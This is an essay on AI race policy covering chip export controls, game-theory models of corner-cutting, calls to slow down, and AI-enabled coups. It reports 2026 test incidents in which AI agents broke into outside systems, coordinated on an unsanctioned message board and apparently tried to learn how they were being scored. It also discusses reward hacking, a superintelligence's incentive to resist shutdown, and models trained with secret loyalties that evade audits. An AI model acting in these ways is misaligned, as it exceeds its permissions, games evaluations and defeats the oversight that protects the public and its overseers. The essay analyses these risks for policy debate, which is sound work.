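The American AI Exports Program is the main tool for these sales. Companies form consortia to offer "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said continued American leadership depends on exports to allies. Advocates of a hard line on China also support the programme. In *American AI Exports Program* (2025), the Foundation for Defense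 of Democracies, a Washington research group, called it a chance to "cement" the American lead.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the details at the AI summit in India in February 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, a "national champions" initiative would connect partner countries' leading AI companies to the American stack. Buyers could get financing through the World Bank and American lending agencies, and a new technology corps within the Peace Corps would help them use AI in public services. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also lists an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

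Kratsios told governments that real "AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology for their people, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He advised them to seek strategic autonomy rather than full self-sufficiency. His advice addresses buyers' fear of dependence, but the export strategy benefits the United States partly by making them dependent. Chavez observes in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) that many countries are already trying to rely less on American suppliers.

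The selection rules favour proposals that compete with China. Each consortium had to name a target country or region and the foreign competition there, according to *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a guide by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. A proposal was stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer who was also considering technology from a "country of concern".

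Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed in June, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose 33 consortia under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Selection brings government help with marketing, priority attention to export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but not a contract, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. From 30 November, companies could also form a consortium for a single deal and supply only the parts the buyer needed.

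The Commerce Department announced the 33 consortia on 16 November, the same day it tightened controls on chips going to foreign data centres, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. An exporter may therefore get help from one part of the department to win a customer and need a licence from another to supply that customer.

Many of these sales might have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. In a public comment, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had similarly advised spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. Microsoft sold to foreign governments long before the programme existed, so the number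 of consortia or signed deals is a poor measure of the programme's effect. A better measure would be the number of contracts that American companies won against Chinese bidders because of federal help.

### A coalition rather than a fortress

In mid-2026 conservative writers used the argument for exports to oppose the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access, the renting of computing power from chips in another country's data centre without importing them. Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the bill in *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (The Blaze, 2026).

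Choudhary agreed that Chinese companies should not be allowed to rent chips they are barred from buying. But the version the House had passed covered any "foreign person", including customers in friendly countries, whenever the commerce secretary saw a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. He expected cloud companies to respond to such vague terms by refusing whole categories of customers, who would then turn to Chinese suppliers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei.

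He would instead base the rules on how much lasting capability a transaction transfers. Handing over a frontier model's weights would require a licence far more often than ordinary use of a monitored service. NATO members and partners such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would get privileged access if they met strict security standards. Licensing decisions would have deadlines, and companies that had checked their customers in good faith would have legal protection.

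Choudhary and The American Conservative both cite reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models. If it does, customers whom Washington turns away will not be able to get them either. Choudhary answers that second-tier Chinese companies are competing for these customers, and he may be right that a cheaper, adequate model would satisfy many of them. But neither essay gives figures for customers lost to American restrictions.

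Choudhary's position is closer to Amodei's plan for a coalition than the word "fortress" suggests. The main difference is that Choudhary fears rules so broad that they restrict friendly countries, while Amodei fears gaps that let China catch up.

### Selling chips to China

Huang would go further and sell to China itself. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He argues that export restrictions give Huawei a protected home market, where it can earn money for research, improve its chips and persuade Chinese engineers to write software for them. Huawei can then sell the chips and software together abroad. If Nvidia competes in China, Huawei loses revenue and Chinese developers stay with American tools.

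David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, used this argument in July 2025 to defend sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. He said Washington should not give Huawei the entire Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a less capable product.

The argument is older than the Trump administration's policy. A year after the first broad chip controls, CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023) warned that the controls could weaken American firms' market dominance, and with it a means of governing AI. The Hindustan Times columnist makes a related case for remote access. By letting Chinese developers use chips in offshore data centres, he writes, the United States drew business away from Chinese chip factories and may have gained a view of the data going in and out. Renting chips also gives Washington more control than selling them,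 because an American supplier can end a rental but cannot recall a chip already in Shanghai.

Huang's position allows for some limits on sales. In his Senate testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he put American infrastructure around the world first among his principles, but added that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Nvidia had already accepted on 30 November that Congress and the administration should limit which chips go to countries of concern, and how many. The practical dispute is therefore about where to set those limits. Nvidia has a large financial interest in the answer. Huang once put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

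### The reply from supporters of tight controls

Supporters of tight controls answer that Chinese developers can train better models with American chips whether or not the sales hurt Huawei. Amodei repeated in December that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chaired Huang's Senate hearing, said the race was "not simply about market share". His Democratic counterpart, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit before security and said Nvidia's customers had included Chinese military companies, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

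Controls can also protect American market share. CNAS recommended restricting chipmaking equipment partly so that China would have fewer complete AI systems to sell abroad. It is therefore consistent for Rubio to want the world to run on American technology and also to support equipment controls, which he told senators in June 2026 were crucial to keeping the American edge.

Opponents of denial object that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. Another Lawfare article attributes this to inconsistent policy, which let China stockpile equipment and use advanced chips remotely whenever the rules were loose. It argues that Cold War controls were more consistent, partly because technology companies depended on the government, which funded 65% of American research in 1960. Companies now have more power to resist controls that cost them sales.

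Each side also fears a loss that would be hard to reverse. A chip sold to China can train models for years, and customers who have built on another supplier's technology may not return when Washington relaxes its rules. Which danger is greater depends largely on timing. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, computing power in the next two years matters more than market share in 2035. If AI spreads gradually, as earlier technologies did, early sales have time to produce the revenue, standards and habits that exporters hope for.

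Dependence is also hard to use as leverage. Washington could threaten to cut off Chinese developers who relied on Nvidia, but a credible threat would give them a reason to prepare alternatives. The leverage would last only while Chinese chips remained clearly worse or too scarce.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two strategies lead to different predictions about what happens when American chips go on sale in China.

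| What to observe | Finding that would support sales | Finding that would support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for Chinese chips | They fall when American chips are available | They hold steady because buyers want both |
| Chinese chipmakers' output | Unsold stock leads them to expand more slowly | They sell everything they can make |
| Software | Developers write mainly for Nvidia's tools | Developers adapt their software to Chinese chips anyway |
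| Use of American chips | Mostly routine services | Mostly training of frontier models |
| Buyers in other countries | Those refused American chips buy Chinese ones | China has too few good chips to supply them |

Washington's licences to sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, could have tested this argument in 2026, but Beijing restricted imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

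Beijing's restrictions support one part of Huang's argument, since officials would hardly need to hold back American chips if Chinese companies preferred domestic ones. But they also show that Beijing can limit China's dependence on American chips whatever Washington allows. According to reporting that CNA cites, Chinese officials planned to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, while steering them towards Chinese processors for running finished models. Under that arrangement, China would use American chips to build better models and still reserve much of its market for its own chipmakers.

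Prices suggest that China is short of computing power. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. In such a shortage, Chinese chipmakers can probably sell whatever usable chips they produce, so an imported H200 would add to China's total without displacing a domestic chip. However, the figure comes from one person's account of an unofficial market, and Beijing's import limits probably raised the price. Even in a shortage, American chips could slow Huawei by giving engineers less reason to adapt their software to its products.

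A better test may come from the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Huang's claim that American chips displace Chinese ones will have its first substantial support if the three companies buy fewer Chinese chips as the cards arrive, but if they buy as many as before, the cards will only have added to China's computing power.

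## The case that racing makes advanced AI less safe

Supporters of tight chip controls and supporters of wide chip sales disagree about how the United States should stay ahead in AI, but both assume that it benefits from staying ahead. Many safety researchers think no country can safely win a race to superintelligence, because the winner could not control the system it had built. Someone can accept that AI will upset the balance of power and that a world run from Beijing would be terrible, but still expect an American victory in a hurried race to end badly for Americans.

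Much then depends on how one weighs domination by an authoritarian rival against human loss of control over AI. Suppose, for illustration, that racing lowers the chance of the first from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of the second from 10% to 25%. Racing would make sense only to someone who thought domination more than one and a half times as bad as losing control. Since losing control could mean human extinction, few people would think so. Those who favour racing usually believe that it adds much less to the risk of losing control, or that falling behind would add much more to the risk of domination.

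### Three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a rival may overtake the country that starts the race, that the race may cause a war, and that people may lose control of AI altogether. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war.

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States. Supporters of racing would reply that this is a reason to go faster. The risk of losing counts against racing only if American speed leads China to speed up too. Rendall and colleagues think it could, because they believe China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

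A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even let software decide on a launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than stocks of missiles or aircraft, so two governments could disagree about who was stronger and both enter a war expecting to win. Finally, a government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack while it still could.

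Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely such an attack is. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war over a threatened shift in power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a disarming first strike would fail, but a government that wrongly feared one might still fire too soon.

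The new danger is that people could lose control of AI systems. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to act as its designers intend. In a common training method, developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about the system's goals, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A superintelligence might harm people without hating them, for example by using up resources they need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could achieve almost none of its aims once it was off.

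The likelihood of this danger is uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues argue that the danger is so grave that even people who think it improbable should act on it.

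Critics of racing expect it to make advanced AI less safe. Developers can build advanced AI faster if they do not care whether it is safe, so competition would take time, money and staff away from alignment. Governments would keep more secrets, which would hinder joint safety research and public debate. The least cautious competitor could decide the outcome for everyone. One survey found 72 projects aimed at human-level general AI in 37 countries in 2020, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

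### Tegmark's critique of the entente strategy

Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes Amodei's entente strategy, thinks it would start what he calls a "suicide race", in which disaster strikes everyone as soon as anyone reaches the goal. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner at least ends up stronger than its rival. He thinks a Western rush to scale up AI would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners.

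He expects developers to learn how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone learns how to control it. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. His argument depends on the order of these discoveries, not on whether AGI arrives in three years or fifteen. He also doubts that any company has a secret plan for control, because a company with such a plan would have every reason to share it. If that company lost the race, it would be far better off if the winner's AI stayed under control.

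Tegmark wants governments to promote "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, but could not develop potentially uncontrollable AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe. He points out that regulators already demand this of jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. Under his proposal, the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and could later harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

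The plan is attractive because neither government would have to trust the other at the start. But each would have to believe that AGI was as dangerous as Tegmark says, and a government that doubted it would see its rival's restraint only as a chance to pull ahead. The comparison with jet engines is also limited, because engineers can estimate a failure rate from long experience with similar engines, while nobody has experience running a superintelligence. And the line between tools and AGI is blurred, since companies now sell general-purpose agents as tools, even though these agents write software and use the internet on their own.

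### Whether racing serves the country that races

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether racing is in a country's own interest, setting aside what would be best for the world. They score each outcome, but only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome for a country | As supporters of racing see it | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
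| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the supporters' version, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because they think it would raise the risk of several kinds of catastrophe. Alignment would prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. People could still misuse an AI that obeyed them, or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. They could also gradually hand over decisions to AI until nobody was in charge. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are all slow.

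Critics of racing also dispute the claim that it helps safety research by giving researchers advanced models to study sooner. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI that helps with research could let them do more safety work each month, but companies in a race would have a strong incentive to use the extra labour to make their models more capable.

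Racing also reduces the value of safety research, much of which is useful only if developers can hold back when they find a danger. Tests that reveal a dangerous ability achieve little if the company must release the model anyway because a competitor is close behind.

The score for racing while the rival holds back falls from 4 to 3 because the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, or it could lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with their changes, a country never does worse by racing. If the rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back.

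Their case therefore depends on two further claims. The first is that cooperation has its own benefits, such as shared safety research, which would make mutual restraint better than racing alone. The second is that racing makes a rival more likely to race, while restraint makes it less likely to. If both claims are true, each country should hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

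### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to show how competition could lead careful developers to take risks. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

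A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its "enmity", written e, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ and enmity both at 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9). The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it was under complete safety.

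The general rule comes from the same balance. With n teams at safety level s, a small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with a probability of 1/n. Gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n), up to a limit of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

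| Teams and what they know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, ignorant of all capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Two teams, aware of both capabilities | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams, ignorant of all capabilities | 80% | 60% |
| Five teams, aware of all capabilities | 83% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more information about rivals, because a leading team that knows a rival is close takes risks that it might not take otherwise. The importance of skill also affects the risk. If µ is 2, differences in ability outweigh what a team can gain by cutting corners, and two teams that know nothing about each other's ability choose complete safety even at an enmity of 1.

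These percentages depend on several simple assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that taking fewer precautions always speeds a team up. If unsafe systems cause accidents that delay their developers, the incentive to cut corners shrinks or disappears. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, that the teams cannot make agreements, and that no regulator oversees them. At an enmity of 1, teams consider a disaster no worse than an enemy's victory, so teams that feared extinction more than defeat would be more careful. However, the model could also understate the risk, because it assumes that every team knows the true danger, and a real developer who underestimated it would cut more corners.

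The practical lessons lend support to both sides. The case for fewer teams would favour Aschenbrenner's plan to merge American companies into a national project, while the case for less enmity would favour talks with China. Inspections that build trust might also reveal how close the race is.

### Whether a lead buys time for caution

The model also supports the reply that a large lead makes the leader safer. When both teams know who is ahead and enmity is 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could drop its precautions and pass it. A leader who is 0.2 ahead therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster, and one who is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk. Aschenbrenner similarly says that a country two years ahead could pause to make its AI safe.

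How the leader gets its lead affects safety. In the model, capability is a matter of luck, but a country that gains a lead by hurrying takes extra risks on the way and reaches dangerous AI sooner. Slowing the rival, for instance with export controls, avoids that problem but may increase enmity. The leader's safety level in the model is its lead divided by enmity. If its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 1, its safety level stays at 0.4.

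A country's lead also differs from a company's lead. The United States could be two years ahead of China while Anthropic and OpenAI were two weeks apart. Each company would still have a reason to release its next model quickly, and only an agreement or a law could turn the national lead into time for testing.

Rendall and colleagues question how Aschenbrenner's plan would end. He seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and that it would then either accept American safety rules or have its government removed at an acceptable cost. He also assumes that Washington would want strict safety rules, though they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. In a later post, Tegmark describes a camp of safety researchers who want to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think superintelligence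 is inevitable and would rather their own side built it.

Whether a lead would produce caution is thus mostly a question about how leaders behave, and events since 2025 offer some evidence.

### The race as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies have often argued that the country must avoid safeguards to stay ahead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". If leaders used their lead for safety, one would instead expect governments to add safeguards while they were ahead.

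The clearest example of competition with China being used to argue against AI regulation is a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium, but Congress did not enact it. The executive branch and the industry made similar arguments. Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit that February that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and OpenAI warned the government in March of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

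Companies have invoked a race with China since the mid-2010s, long before large language models, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They used it to oppose a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms, among other measures. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

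Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation would improve security only if the resulting lead lasted, the rules slowed developers considerably, and the benefit of extra speed outweighed the lost protection against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Abiri finds that none of these conditions holds. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

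A shrinking gap shows that a lead may be brief, though people who want to race would take it as a reason to hurry. Abiri's claim that good rules can help innovation is harder to apply to AI, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. But even if rules don't speed companies up, they may slow them very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific measures safety advocates ask for would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that is roughly right, the moratorium's supporters were willing to give up a lot of protection for very little speed.

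### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

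Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

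*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists further incidents at OpenAI. Its agents turned a German software wiki into a message board, got into a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics, and collected American census data with access keys they found online. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

These cases are good evidence that leading developers cannot reliably contain or direct their most capable systems, but weaker evidence that racing is the cause, since a developer that isn't rushing can also misconfigure a test. Investigators could connect an incident to competition if they found that a company had shortened its checks or ignored a warning to get ahead of a competitor. But that competitor might well be another American company, in which case a larger lead over China would not have prevented the accident.

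The incidents may also weaken the assumption that developers go faster by taking fewer precautions. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If accidents regularly cause such delays, a careful developer may be no slower than a careless one.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

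He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

- Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, to check their safety practices and training methods.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

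Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI, but he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic had once been wary of binding rules. The AI Now Institute recounts that the company first opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

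Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories had already acknowledged that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, and asked for government support for a global effort.

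Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed one, though they favoured better alignment and safety, according to Business Today's *AI safety or market control?* The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of using the moment to secure their market position. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

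In the same essay, Amodei still urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and renewed his calls for controls on chips and distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) says he also acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. In effect, he treats the lead as time that companies should now begin to use. However, the chip controls that would make it safer for democracies to slow down may also make China less willing to join them. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

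Some analysts think the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Parrack, who takes the safety case for granted, argues that the country's real advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's. Because AI does more and more of the research, American companies could match China's pace with a fraction of their chips and devote the rest to safety, security and ordinary use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, distilling their models and adopting methods that have already worked. If American companies released less, Chinese developers would have less to follow. Both arguments depend on keeping the chips and the secrets in the United States, and Chinese developers might invent more themselves if they had less to copy.

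Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

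The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that becomes more careful alone is more likely to lose, so the teams would need an agreement to avoid a race to the bottom. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, the companies can slow down together only with the government's help, and the president opposes a slowdown.

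### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states' fear of one another could restrain an AI race. That January, Wang had told Trump to win the "AI War". The paper calls the balance it describes mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this balance, no major power would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by military force as a last resort.

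Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in the idea because it could gain time without requiring trust. They worry most about escalation. As companies and governments protect their data centres better, sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might also misread the evidence and attack a data centre that was doing nothing unusual.

The threat works only if leaders believe that their rivals consider superintelligence dangerous enough to fight over, and know roughly which projects would provoke an attack. It is clear which act would invite nuclear retaliation, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight. Deterrence would probably also be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres to make the same progress, so rivals will have fewer targets to threaten.

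Deterrence could make AI itself more dangerous, because each state would want systems trained to outwit and resist its enemies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the proposal outright, because a race might also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say whether deterrence or a race would be riskier.

### How to tell whether leaders spend a lead on safety

One sign of a company's caution would be the share of its computing power it devotes to safety, if outsiders can check it. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, never provided the promised share. OpenAI was then among the world's leading developers, so this counts against the idea that leaders become cautious on their own.

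Pauses and cancelled releases are better evidence, because the company gives something up. But those at OpenAI in September 2026 followed public accidents, and a company that stops after an accident may have no choice. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a model because of a warning in private tests while a competitor was about to release its own. Embedded evaluators could confirm such a case if their contracts let them publish their findings without the company's approval.

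Governments can be judged in a similar way. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China, and used this as a reason not to slow down. A president who intended to use the lead for safety could say in advance how many months' lead would be enough, and what tests companies would have to run once the country had it.

The most direct measure of whether companies use a longer lead for caution would be the time between the end of a model's training and its release. If the American lead grew from six months to twelve and companies spent three more months on testing, they would be using half of the gain for caution. If the time before release stayed the same, the extra months would have gone into building the next model.

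## The case that concentrating AI concentrates power

If the leading country used its extra months well and alignment research succeeded, it would matter a great deal whom its extremely capable AI obeyed. Critics who worry about concentration of power argue that democracies could win the lead, keep their AI under control and still end up with rulers whom nobody can remove.

These critics agree with supporters of a democratic lead that AI would free a dictator from depending on soldiers, police and informers, and they point out that an elected president depends on such people too.

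### How AI could free rulers from other people

In August 1991, elite troops in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within three days. Civilians can also resist. Civil servants can leak an illegal order, prosecutors can resign over it, and workers can strike until the government withdraws it. Constitutions depend on such people because courts have no troops. If AI systems and robots did these people's jobs, a ruler could keep governing without the support of most of the population.

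Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, and inside each one a small number of executives and engineers can use the newest model before anyone outside. The computers that train a model can later run millions of copies of it, so those few people could direct a workforce larger than most governments have.

Rivalry with China also gives governments reasons to keep secret what their AI can do and who is using it. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. Legislators cannot openly debate what they learn in closed briefings, and journalists can hardly investigate a system they do not know exists. Each secret may be justified, but together they could hide an abuse of power from the people able to stop it.

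Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse the most extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that once AI is more capable than people in every area, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen and propose safeguards against each.

| Route | How it would work | Main safeguards |
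|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of government or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader | Train official AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Someone inside an AI company trains models to serve a hidden master; they pass the army's tests and act later | Audit models for hidden loyalties; buy military AI from several independent suppliers |
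| Exclusive access | A few people keep far stronger AI to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion | Give several institutions access to the same capabilities; let outsiders oversee the developer |

Secret loyalty is the strangest route but may be the hardest to block. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass a hidden loyalty on to every later model. Auditors would have to find the loyalty before that happens, and they cannot yet reliably infer a model's goals from its behaviour. Buying from several suppliers helps even when audits fail, because a plotter would have to corrupt several companies at once.

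Timing is a weak point in the argument. Armies still consist mostly of people, and replacing them with robots would take years of building and testing, during which others could object. Davidson and colleagues would answer that plotters need only enough force to hold a capital for a few days and enough confusion elsewhere to keep everyone else from acting.

### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the leading American companies into a national project would put the most advanced AI under one chain of command. Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

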